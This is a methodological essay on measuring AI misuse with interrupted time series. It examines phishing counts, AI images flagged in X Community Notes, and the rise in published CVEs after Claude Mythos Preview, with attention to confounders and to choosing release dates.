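Measuring whether volume rose requires a count of attacks. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, publishes one of the longest-running counts. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) uses it to argue that language models had not caused a surge in phishing. The paper also cites the FBI's complaint centre, which recorded no notable increase in phishing between 2022 and 2023.

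The counts up to the end of 2023 come from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* and its report for the 4th quarter of 2023. The later counts come from APWG's review of 2025 (APWG, 2026) and its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Phishing attacks |
|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 1,270,883 |
| October–December 2022 | 1,350,037 |
| January–March 2023 | 1,624,144 |
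| April–June 2023 | 1,286,208 |
| July–September 2023 | 999,956 |
| October–December 2023 | 1,077,501 |
| April–June 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| October–December 2025 | 853,244 |
| January–March 2026 | 971,181 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,069,681 |

Whether attacks appear to have increased after ChatGPT's release depends on where the series ends. They were already at a record level before the release, and they rose by 20% in the first quarter of 2023, the first full quarter after it. By the end of the year, they had fallen well below their level before the release.

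The main known confounder is that Freenom, a company that gave away internet domain names and was popular with phishers, stopped registering new domains in January 2023. Attacks then fell, from which Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that phishers were limited by their supply of domains rather than by the time it took to write emails. If so, a better writing tool would not have let them attack more people.

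Freenom probably explains only part of the drop, as APWG acknowledges. In earlier years, phishers used Freenom domains for 14% of attacks worldwide, according to Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape 2023*. But monthly attacks fell by 49%, from 597,789 in April to 306,847 in June, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2023*. Unless Freenom's share had grown a lot, something else must have contributed, which weakens the argument that domains were the bottleneck.

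Another count moved the other way. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Trends May July 2023* reports a drop in attacks from February to April and a 21% rise from May to July. The choice of count could therefore reverse the apparent effect of any model released that spring. The centre's figures come from the consultancy Interisle. CircleID's *Phishers exploit cybercrime supply chain despite availability of effective countermeasures* (2024) reports that Interisle found just under 1.9 million attacks in the year to April 2024, less than 3% more than the year before. APWG counted over 3.7 million in the first eleven of those months, even though Interisle uses APWG's data as one of its four sources.

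APWG's count is also a poor measure of email volume, because APWG defines an "attack" as a unique phishing website. A sender who uses a language model to write ten times as many emails for the same site adds nothing to the total, and a BEC email that only asks for a bank transfer needs no site. The flat total is therefore only weak evidence against an increase in malicious email.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda offer two further explanations for the lack of a surge. Attackers may have been adopting the models gradually, which would delay any rise. Or polished writing may be of little use to some scammers. The researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that these scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also describe adoption as low. The estimate for spam contradicts this but not their claim about volume, since spammers could have switched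 tools without sending more.

### Newer figures

APWG counted 3.76 million phishing attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of about 1%. Its June 2026 total of 425,808 was the highest for any month since April 2023. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* recorded 43% more phishing reports in May to July 2026 than in the previous three months. Phishing therefore probably rose in mid-2026, but neither count shows why. APWG's total for April to June was still 34% below the peak in early 2023.

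The number of different phishing emails reported to APWG has fluctuated much more, falling from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rising to 83,951 in the second. APWG warns that mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it because they treat the messages as harmful, so a change in those systems could look like a change in phishing. A single gang can also shift the BEC figures. Attacks that requested a wire transfer rose by 88% in the second quarter of 2026, and APWG's report attributes much of the increase to a group called Scripted Sparrow.

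Security companies have published far larger increases. American Banker's *Fraudsters have a new use for generative AI* cites one company's report of a twelvefold rise in phishing emails since ChatGPT's release. *AI Drives Sharp Rise in Phishing Volume* (Grant, 2026) reports that filters flagged a phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with every 42 seconds in 2024. The rate more than doubled in a year when APWG's count barely changed. Like OpenAI's reports to NCMEC, these figures need a denominator, such as the number of protected mailboxes.

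MIT Technology Review cited the April 2025 estimate as recently as February 2026, according to Barracuda (2026). Barracuda already has the data for a more useful series. It could publish the number of malicious emails per 1,000 protected mailboxes each month, using one fixed version of its filter and separating the messages that detectors flag as AI-written from the rest. If AI-written email were replacing human-written email, the human-written rate would fall as the AI-written rate rose. If it were additional, the human-written rate would stay level and the total would rise.

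## AI images and videos flagged on X across many releases

On the social network X, users identify AI-made images and videos, whereas Barracuda used software to recognise AI-written email. X's Community Notes programme, which began as a pilot in January 2021, lets volunteer contributors write a short correction to a post they consider misleading. X shows the note to everyone only if other contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. X publishes the notes with their dates, so anyone can count how many concern AI-made images and videos.

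In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) used the Community Notes X had released by 6 January 2026. They kept the 1.8 million notes that describe a post as misleading, searched them for words such as "photo" and "footage", and downloaded the posts attached to the matching notes. This gave them 66,135 cases with images and 86,131 with videos.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* sorts the cases into three categories: real material with a false description (miscaptioned), edited material and AI-generated material. Software searched each note for telling phrases, such as "deepfake" or "photoshopped". Gemma 3, a Google model that processes both text and images, then assigned a category based on the note, the post and any images. For videos, it used only the text. When the two methods disagreed, Gemma classified the case again, given both answers, and the case got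 the majority label. According to the paper's supplement, the phrases matched only about a quarter of the cases, so Gemma alone labelled the rest.

| Category | Images | Agreement with hand labels | Videos | Agreement with hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 39,820 | 92% | 65,095 | 91% |
| Edited | 15,397 | 95% | 8,030 | 88% |
| AI-generated | 10,785 | 91% | 11,060 | 87% |

The agreement figures come from 600 cases that the researchers checked by hand, 100 for each category of image and video. The figures are high, but even a small error rate in a large category can affect many posts. If 9% of the "miscaptioned" videos belong elsewhere, that is about 5,900 videos, more than half the number labelled as AI-generated. A constant error rate would not distort the trend much, but the sample is too small to show whether the rate was constant, since it probably included only about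 14 AI images from 2023.

The labels also reflect what contributors alleged, because Gemma was told to treat the note as the main evidence, and contributors can be wrong. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that challenged genuine footage of a "No Kings" protest and spread as a screenshot before contributors had finished rating it. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) applied a stricter rule, counting a post as AI-generated only if a contributor said so in a note that was rated helpful. This rule removes many bad notes, but it makes the count also depend on how many ratings volunteers have time to give.

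### The rise and the releases

The dataset contains 1,524 AI images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025. The number of videos also rose, especially in the most recent months, while the number of edited items stayed fairly stable.

Deleted posts may explain some of the rise. Chrysidis and colleagues started with 112,629 notes that mentioned images and lost 41% of them, mostly because the post was no longer accessible. They lost 36% of the notes that mentioned videos. Older posts have had more time to disappear, so the early counts are probably too low. If a fifth of posts vanished each year, a constant number of AI images would appear to grow by 56% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. The observed rise is much larger than that. An analyst could avoid the problem by classifying the notes alone, because X keeps publishing a note after its post is gone.

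Chrysidis and colleagues write that the surges "often align with major generative model releases". They point to DALL-E 3, GPT-4o's image generation and Google's Nano Banana Pro for images, and to OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 for videos. Their evidence is a chart of monthly counts with the release dates marked. They don't fit a trend, project a counterfactual or estimate an effect, so the chart cannot show how many of the flagged items would have appeared without the releases.

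### Which date counts as the release

Chrysidis and colleagues date the public release of DALL-E 3 to August 2024, but OpenAI had unveiled the model in September 2023 and added it to ChatGPT for paying users on 19 October 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI integrates its latest image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT app* (2023). Platformer's *How to see the future using DALL-E 3* noted at the October launch that anyone could already use the model free through Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. On 8 August 2024, OpenAI let free ChatGPT users make two images a day with it, as Android Authority (2024) reported.

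To measure DALL-E 3's effect, an analyst should use October 2023 as the interruption date, because that is when people who might misuse the model could first use it for free. August 2024 suits the narrower question of whether opening the model to free ChatGPT users added to what Bing users and subscribers were already doing. It may have added little, since free ChatGPT users were limited to two images a day.

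An analyst who chooses the wrong interruption date can find an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose X users flagged 100 AI images a month for a year, DALL-E 3 then caused the count to rise by 10 a month from October 2023, and opening it to free users in August 2024 had no effect. An analyst who uses August 2024 as the interruption date would fit the earlier trend to 22 months of data, the last ten of which already include DALL-E 3's effect. That trend projects 230 images for July 2025, while the true count is 320. The analyst would wrongly attribute the 90 extra images that month to the free tier, and would miss most of the 220 that came from the October release.

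GPT-4o has the same problem. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, added image generation on 25 March 2025, and gave free access to that feature in April 2025, the date Chrysidis and colleagues use. The May 2024 date is irrelevant to images. Either of the others is defensible, but the analyst should choose one before looking at the counts.

### Releases a few weeks apart

A segmented regression can include several interruption dates. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, used 12 OpenAI releases as possible dates. They studied 137,154 posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025 and presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference. A language model labelled each post by subject. For each subject, they calculated its share of the day's posts, smoothed over 30 days, and fitted this equation to 1,034 days:

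Y_t = b0 + g1·max(0, t − τ1) + g2·max(0, t − τ2) + … + g12·max(0, t − τ12)

Y_t is the subject's share on day t, and b0 is its starting level. Each τ (tau) is the date of a release. The expression max(0, t − τ) is zero until that date and then counts the days since, so each g is the change in slope at one release. The model does not allow a sudden change in level at a release.

The regression has no term for an earlier trend, because Dai and colleagues assume that a subject's share would stay roughly constant if nothing affected it. That would be a poor assumption for misuse that was already growing, because the regression would attribute the earlier growth to the earliest releases. In that case, an analyst should add the usual trend term, b1·T.

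The software picked the combination of dates that fitted best and added another bend only if it improved the fit enough. Dai and colleagues repeated this on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept the bends that appeared in at least half of them. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, with an upward bend on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. The trend in posts about feeling attached to the chatbot also bent upwards that day.

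Dai and colleagues call this a simplified interrupted time series and make no formal causal claim. Their caution is justified, because the trend line can bend only at the 12 listed dates, none of which falls between 10 January and 13 May 2024. If posts about therapy had started to rise in April, when OpenAI was rolling out ChatGPT's memory feature, the software would probably have put the bend at GPT-4o's release. The trend for posts containing long, poetic AI-written prose bends at 30 July 2024, when OpenAI released Advanced Voice Mode. There is no obvious reason a voice feature would produce more of this prose, so the cause was probably something else from around that time.

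Resampling the posts shows whether the bend depends on which posts were sampled. It cannot rule out outside events as the cause, because every resample covers the same months and includes the same events.

When two releases are close together, it is also hard to separate their effects with the regression. Suppose X users flag 1,000 AI images a week, and two image generators come out three weeks apart. Only the first has an effect, which grows by 10 images each week and reaches 200 after 20 weeks. A model that attributes the whole increase to the second generator, with growth of 12.6 images a week from its release, fits almost as well. The two curves never differ by more than 30 images in a week, while chance typically moves a count of 1,000 by about 32. The analyst can still estimate the combined effect of the two releases fairly well, and should report that instead of dividing it between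 them.

By autumn 2026, releases were even closer together. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 nine days earlier. In a monthly series, the terms for these two models would be identical, so no regression could separate their effects. A weekly series would have only one observation between them. Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October, so an analyst would also have to decide whether to count that as a release date.

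### Finding a release near any surge

With so many releases, a surge will often follow one by coincidence. About two-thirds of the days that Dai and colleagues studied fall within 30 days of one of their 12 dates, so a surge on a random day would have about a two-in-three chance of seeming to line up with a release. Their fuller timeline has more than 40 OpenAI launches and other events, and Chrysidis and colleagues could also choose from other companies' models. A match between a surge and a release is therefore weak evidence, unless the researchers listed the dates beforehand and counted the releases with no surge after them.

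Testing many outcomes creates a similar risk. *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (Brogly and McElroy, 2025) measured 175 language features, such as pronoun frequency, in 451 million headlines and links from September 2016 to June 2023. It ran one interrupted time series regression per feature for ChatGPT and another for Microsoft Copilot, 350 in all. If neither chatbot had any effect, about 17 of these would still show a significant slope change at the usual 5% threshold.

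The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 350 tests, a p-value would have to be below about 0.00014. Brogly and McElroy instead tested placebo dates: the releases of GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the announcement of Gopher, a DeepMind model that the public could not use. Of the 104 features that seemed to change after ChatGPT or Copilot, 91 had also seemed to change at at least one of these earlier dates.

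Chance alone would not produce so many failures. The more likely causes are that Brogly and McElroy did not correct for autocorrelation, which they said would take too much time and memory, and that they fitted straight lines to years of changing web data. A stricter threshold would not fix either problem, so testing placebo dates was more informative than a Bonferroni correction would have been. They discarded the 91 features and reported the other 13 as possible effects. Even 13 may be too many, because their table appears to mark seven of them as significant at the date of either GPT-3 or Gopher.

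Dai and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction across 86 subjects only when testing for a change over the whole period. For the bends, 86 subjects and 12 dates give 1,032 possible findings, and nobody knows how often a false one would appear in half of the resamples. Moving all 12 dates by several weeks and rerunning the analysis would give a rough estimate.

### Changes in who writes the notes

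The number of AI images flagged can rise when Community Notes gains contributors, even if the number posted stays the same. X opened Community Notes to more countries in stages during 2023 and 2024, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, and 1.4 million people had enrolled by March 2026.

News events can move the count in either direction. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, less than two weeks before DALL-E 3 reached ChatGPT, and the war brought many misleading images. An interrupted time series with a break that month could not separate the effects of the war and the release. Contributors also could not keep up. ProPublica reviewed 2,000 debunked posts about the conflict and found that about 80% had no note. X also announced during this period that it had improved the software that matches a note to other copies of the same image, which may have reduced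 the need for new notes.

Contributors increasingly use AI to identify AI content. About 9% of the notes on AI images name a specific model or tool. Grok, the chatbot built into X, accounts for nearly half of such mentions across the image dataset, and many notes link to its answers as evidence. Grok can also make and edit images, so a mention may mean either that it produced the picture or that a contributor used it to identify the picture as fake. Because contributors use chatbots this way, a better one could help them recognise more AI images. An analyst would then see a rise in flagged images at the release date even if nobody had used the new model to deceive.

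AI also writes some of the notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that X released an interface for automated note writers in June 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X did not admit the first automated writer until 2 September. OpenAI released Sora 2 later that month. R Street Institute counted 93 AI-written notes in September 2025, far too few to explain a sudden surge in flagged videos, but by February 2026 there were 8,109.

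AI writers also marked a larger share of their notes as concerning manipulated media, 39% over seven months compared with 13% for human writers. Human writers produced between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. At those rates, AI writers would have added about 3,200 notes on manipulated media in February, raising the total number of such notes by between 34% and 44% with no change in what people posted. The dataset of Chrysidis and colleagues ends before February, but they designed it to grow with each new release of notes. In June 2026, a single AI system wrote 41% of all proposed notes, according to Miller and colleagues.

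### Replacing the contributors with a detector

Running one detector over all the images would prevent changes in who writes the notes from affecting the results, but detectors have become worse at recognising new AI images. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems, including the specialised detectors RINE and B-Free and the general models Gemma 3 and Grok, on about 21,700 images from 2023 to 2025. Half the images were AI-generated and half were real but miscaptioned.

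| System | AI images recognised, early 2023 | AI images recognised, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 75% | 39% |
| B-Free | 71% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 | 82% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61% | 46% |

RINE wrongly flagged 31% of the real images over the whole period, and this rate stayed fairly stable, so by late 2025 RINE was only slightly more likely to flag an AI image than a real one. Mislabeled test images cannot explain much of the decline. If 9% of the images labeled as AI were actually photographs, RINE's recognition rate would fall by only about four percentage points.

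The decline would badly distort an interrupted time series. If 20% of images on X were AI-made in both early 2023 and late 2025, RINE would flag 39% of all images in the first period and 32% in the second. An analyst who corrected for errors with the formula used for email, but kept the 2023 recognition rate, would conclude that the AI share had fallen from 20% to 4%.

A better series would be a weekly count of only the notes written by human contributors who were active throughout. Miscaptioned items could serve as a comparison series, since a growing programme or a war would raise both counts, though not necessarily by the same proportion. Edited items would be less suitable, because someone who once used Photoshop may now use an image generator. Contributors may recognise fewer of the newer AI images, so they would need the same regular tests as the IWF's analysts.

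## Software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos Preview

A surge of flagged images on X could follow any of dozens of releases, but one release in 2026 stands out for software security. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own, and let only selected organisations use it. The number of newly published flaws then climbed to record levels. Most people who report a flaw want someone to fix it, so this rise mainly reflects defenders' work, and measuring misuse requires a different time series.

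The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives publicly disclosed software flaws identifying numbers. People call the numbered flaws CVEs. The programme lets several hundred organisations assign the numbers, including software companies, open-source projects and security firms, and they don't all apply the same standard. The team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, reasons that "any bug could be a security bug", so it numbers even bugs that it knows may be harmless. It published the third-highest number of CVEs in 2025, according to Jericho (2026).

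As far as anyone knows, attackers never use most CVEs. Several organisations keep lists of the ones they do use. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps one, and VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, keeps a longer one.

### A release for selected users

An announcement can change behaviour even among people who can't use the model. After 7 April, security researchers had a new reason to search for flaws with the tools they already had. Epoch AI, a research group, mentions growing interest in finding flaws as a possible cause of the rise in CVEs. An analyst who uses the announcement as the interruption date therefore estimates the combined effect of the model and its publicity.

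Anthropic and its partners were already using AI to find vulnerabilities before April 2026. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in open-source software includes findings from November 2025 onwards. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox and works with Anthropic, published 164% more CVEs in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found some of Mozilla's vulnerabilities, according to *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026). An analyst who fits the earlier trend to data up to April would therefore include some of AI's effect in the counterfactual and would probably underestimate the rise.

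For misuse, the most relevant date is when people outside the selected group could first use a model of similar ability. According to Resilient Cyber, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed soon after. The general release of GPT-5.5 is therefore one candidate date, but an analyst who wants a closer match in ability could defend using the release of a later model.

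The effect on attacks may also change direction between these dates. While only defenders have a model, they can fix flaws before attackers find them, which should reduce attacks. Once attackers have a similar model, attacks may increase. A segmented regression with a single break in April could show no effect because the fall and the rise cancel out.

### A forecast from February

Analysts usually choose the shape of the earlier trend after they know the outcome. A forecast published before the event avoids this problem. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, published one for CVEs on 11 February 2026, eight weeks before the announcement.

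Gamblin found that the CVE programme published 20,293 CVEs from January to April, 6,420 (46%) more than the 13,873 expected under a monthly forecast that he attributes to FIRST. That forecast totalled 43,757 for the whole year. But FIRST's published median was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives both the 46% excess and the 59,427 median, although the excess would be much smaller if it were measured against that median.

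The 43,757 figure is the sum of Gamblin's twelve monthly forecasts, so it probably comes from a separate model that produces monthly figures. Gamblin belongs to FIRST's forecasting team, which would explain why he had access to such a model and gave it FIRST's name. The figure is implausibly low as a counterfactual. The programme published about 40,000 CVEs in 2024 and about 48,000 in 2025, so 43,757 would have meant a 9% fall.

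FIRST's published median gives a very different excess. The table spreads 59,427 over the year in the same proportions as Gamblin's monthly forecasts.

| 2026 | CVEs published | Gamblin's forecast | Excess | FIRST's median, spread by month | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,283 | 3,338 | +28% | 4,533 | −6% |
| February | 4,420 | 3,320 | +33% | 4,509 | −2% |
| March | 5,930 | 3,651 | +62% | 4,958 | +20% |
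| April | 5,660 | 3,564 | +59% | 4,840 | +17% |
| Total | 20,293 | 13,873 | +46% | 18,841 | +8% |

The excess shrinks from 6,420 CVEs to about 1,450, and January's excess of 28% becomes a small shortfall. With either baseline, the excess is largest in March, before the announcement, and slightly smaller in April, so these four months don't appear to show a jump caused by Mythos Preview.

FIRST's earlier forecasts can serve as a placebo test, since forecasts also miss when no new model is responsible. Their average error for yearly totals was 7.5%, about the same as the excess of 8%. The 2025 forecast was also too low, and the year's total reached the top of the predicted range on 31 December, according to Computer Weekly.

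A forecast can't rule out other causes of a change. The upper end of FIRST's interval is about twice the median, so AI could nearly double the number of CVEs in a year without taking the total outside the interval.

Daily data from around the announcement would be misleading. On 8 April, the day after the announcement, the programme published 485 CVEs, one of three unusually high daily totals that Gamblin identified. Of these, 164 came from Patchstack, a company that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plug-ins, 69 came from GitHub and 60 came from an update to the Chrome browser. An analyst using a regression discontinuity in time could mistake this coincidence of publishing schedules for an immediate effect of Mythos Preview.

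### Who published the extra CVEs

Gamblin also divided the CVEs by the organization that assigned them. GitHub, which keeps its own database of security advisories for open-source projects, published 785 CVEs from January to April 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837. The two increases total 4,339, equal to about two-thirds of the 6,420 excess over his forecast.

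He concludes that the two assigners explain the excess "almost entirely", which is too strong. Two-thirds leaves a third of the excess unexplained, and he compares growth since 2025 with the error of a forecast for 2026, which are different quantities. Other assigners published fewer CVEs than a year before, including Patchstack (1,391 fewer) and MITRE, which runs the CVE programme (530 fewer).

Much of the growth may come from a change in measurement, as with the child-abuse reports, because CVE counts can rise without anyone finding a new flaw. Gamblin writes that GitHub enlarged its team and began giving CVE numbers to old advisories that had never had one. VulnCheck assigns CVE numbers to flaws that no other assigner has claimed.

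GitHub, however, told VulnCheck that its own increase came from many reporters and projects, according to AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026). This suggests that at least part of the increase was new discovery, though GitHub's staff would also touch many projects if they worked through old advisories. An analyst could check by comparing the date of each CVE with the date of its original advisory and counting only the CVEs for which the two dates are close.

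If old advisories had caused most of the growth, it should have slowed as GitHub finished them. Gamblin expected this in May, weeks after the announcement, and projected about 22,100 CVEs from May to August. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the same public records, counted 57,883 for the first eight months of the year. Subtracting Gamblin's count of 20,293 for the first four months leaves about 37,600 for May to August, 70% more than he projected.

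The rise continued in the autumn. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 14 November the 2026 total was 97,664 in one count and had passed 100,000 in VulnCheck's. Either is about twice the total for 2025, but both were still inside the forecast interval that FIRST published in February. Since the end of August, the CVE programme had published about 540 CVEs a day. At that pace the year would end near 123,000, just above the interval's upper limit of 117,673. Comparison with FIRST's forecast therefore gives no sign of an unusual change in April, and only moderate evidence of one by the end of the year.

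### Serious flaws from 21 organisations

To keep out noisy submissions from less reputable sources, Epoch AI counted only CVEs from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Oracle, Linux and Mozilla. This avoided most of the problem with assigners. Epoch AI also counted only flaws rated high or critical, the top two severity grades. In June 2026, the count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the announcement.

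Epoch AI's sample excludes VulnCheck and includes GitHub only for flaws in GitHub's own products, so the numbering of old advisories for other people's software can't explain the increase. Epoch AI's count is therefore better evidence than the overall total that people were finding more serious flaws.

A later analysis by Epoch AI (2026) put the count at about 1,550 for June and about 2,500 for July. It also raised the earlier monthly record from about 440 to 490, because organisations had added or changed severity ratings after publication. June therefore fell from over 3.5 times the record to about 3.2 times, while July was about five times the revised record. Counts for recent months may also rise as organisations rate more of their flaws, which could make the increase larger again.

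Epoch AI compared the later months with an earlier record instead of projecting a trend. This method would be weak if the rise were only 10 or 20%, but a misjudged trend could hardly explain a fivefold rise within four months of the announcement.

Oracle's update schedule is a more serious concern. Its July update patched 1,449 flaws, an all-time record, according to Carrier Management (2026). Some of these may not have been serious, and some may already have had numbers. But even if all of them counted towards July's 2,500, the other 20 organisations would have published about 1,050, more than twice the old record for the whole group. Oracle's update could explain a large part of the rise from June to July, but it can't fully explain the rise since April.

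The Linux team's low threshold could also inflate the count. Companies also differ in how they assign CVE numbers to bugs. Anthropic's models found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, but Mozilla published only 176 CVEs from January to April, so it can't have given each of those bugs its own number by then. If a company started to number bugs separately, its count would rise even if it found no more bugs.

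Severity ratings can also cause confusion. Trend Micro (2026) reports that the total number of flaws in the first half of 2026 was nearly 50% higher than a year earlier, while the share rated critical roughly halved. These figures imply about a quarter fewer critical flaws, although Epoch AI's count of high and critical flaws had tripled by June. The two sources use different samples, and the ratings may differ too. NIST, the US standards agency that rates flaws for a national database, gave up on scheduling about 29,000 old CVEs for analysis, according to Resilient Cyber. A flaw without a rating can't count as critical, so the critical share may have fallen partly because NIST rated a smaller share of flaws.

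The evidence for an increase in discovery is therefore strong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Mythos Preview. OpenAI started a similar programme for defenders, and researchers everywhere were using older models. As with model releases a few weeks apart, a rise after April can show only the combined effect of these tools and the attention they received.

### From a finding to a number

Credits in the CVE records don't solve this either. By 9 November, VulnCheck had found only 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. But Josh Bressers, a VulnCheck researcher, told The Register that AI was behind most of the surge. Both could be true, because a company that uses a model to check its own code doesn't have to say so. The figure of 442 is therefore a minimum for Anthropic's part, and Bressers' estimate is an informed opinion that public records can't confirm.

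CVEs also appear long after a model finds the flaws. Anthropic's dashboard gives the numbers at each stage on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 629 |
| CVE numbers issued | 230 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, so the main delay is the time people take to check, report and repair flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. That number more than tripled in the next five months. Based on an earlier pace, VulnCheck estimated that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years.

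An analyst who fits a slope change to the CVE series may therefore be measuring how quickly people process findings. If Anthropic had found all 37,966 candidates on one day, CVEs would still appear gradually over years. They would appear faster with more reviewers and more slowly if maintainers were exhausted. Maintainers have already begun to change how they work. Since 26 October, the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, has accepted private reports only for high or critical flaws, and reporters must post the rest in public.

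### What attackers used

A CVE records a flaw that attackers could exploit, whether or not anyone does. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers were first known to exploit in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous half-year, while the number of CVEs grew by 45%. About 200 CVEs had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication, close to VulnCheck's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

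These figures are evidence against an immediate wave of attacks after April. They provide little evidence for or against a delayed one, because signs of exploitation often appear late.

| Time from publication to evidence of exploitation | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Before publication or within 31 days | 191 |
| 32 days to a year | 156 |
| Over a year | 148 |

Attackers may not exploit a flaw for years, and victims may not notice or report an attack. A flaw published in May 2026 can't enter the bottom row until May 2027. At the end of June, VulnCheck had less than three months of data on any flaw published since the announcement, and only days of data on the newest. The 45% rise in CVEs was already visible, but much of any resulting exploitation would not have happened yet.

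VulnCheck also found that the median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have become faster, but a surge of new CVEs can shorten the median by itself. Suppose attackers normally exploit 20 flaws from each month's CVEs, ten within a month and ten after a year. Half of the flaws newly exploited in any month are then recent. If the number of CVEs doubles, attackers exploit 20 recent flaws a month, but still only ten old ones for the next year. Two-thirds of the newly exploited flaws are now recent, so the median falls even though attackers exploit the same share of flaws at the same speed. The number exploited within 31 days stayed steady, which is another reason to doubt that attackers sped up much.

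### Flaws that AI found

VulnCheck tried to test whether flaws found with AI are more dangerous than others. It combined its own list of Anthropic's CVEs with a list from researchers at Berkeley, for a total of 1,061. Attackers had exploited 14 of these (1.3%), compared with 1.4% of all CVEs, so VulnCheck concluded that attackers were no more likely to use AI-discovered flaws than others.

The two percentages measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws that were exploited after publication. The 1.4% is the number of flaws first exploited in the half-year, many of them years old, divided by the number of CVEs published in that half-year. The roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days are a better comparison. If 495 is 1.4% of the half-year's CVEs, there were about 35,000 CVEs, and these 200 flaws are about 0.6% of them. Attackers may use AI-discovered flaws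 about twice as often as others, but some of the 1,061 had been public for longer than 31 days, and 14 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

AI also finds a different mix of flaws. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google's threat analysts found half of AI-discovered flaws allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's machine. Such flaws would attract attackers no matter who found them.

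Defenders' use of AI can also lead to attacks. Early in 2026, an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Greig (2026) reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days. The attackers didn't need the agent, because they could learn of the flaw from the disclosure. An analyst who counted this as misuse of AI would wrongly attribute the AI use to the attackers, although AI-assisted discovery did come before the attacks.

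The same process can prevent attacks. If a company fixes a flaw before criminals discover it, the flaw never appears on a list of exploited flaws. An interrupted time series of exploited flaws would therefore estimate the net effect of help to attackers and help to defenders, which could be small even if both effects were large.

### VulnCheck's several roles

VulnCheck assigns CVE numbers, decides which CVEs to list as exploited and sells data to companies that need to know which flaws to fix. It has a commercial reason to stress that most CVEs pose little danger, because that makes information about the dangerous ones more valuable. Its figures may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to compare them with other lists.

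VulnCheck also affects the count by assigning CVE numbers, as it did for 34 of the 495 exploited flaws. Without those, the half-year total would be 461, only about 2% more than the roughly 450 in the previous half-year. This comparison overstates the effect of VulnCheck's numbering if VulnCheck also numbered some of the earlier flaws. Still, a list of exploited CVEs can grow when a company numbers more of the flaws that attackers were already using.

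For a similar reason, Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of published CVEs. The CVE programme has let more organisations assign CVE numbers, which raises the number of CVEs but, in Zero Day Clock's view, not the number of flaws on exploitation lists. The ratio could therefore fall because more flaws are numbered, even if software is no safer.

### Exploitation up to November

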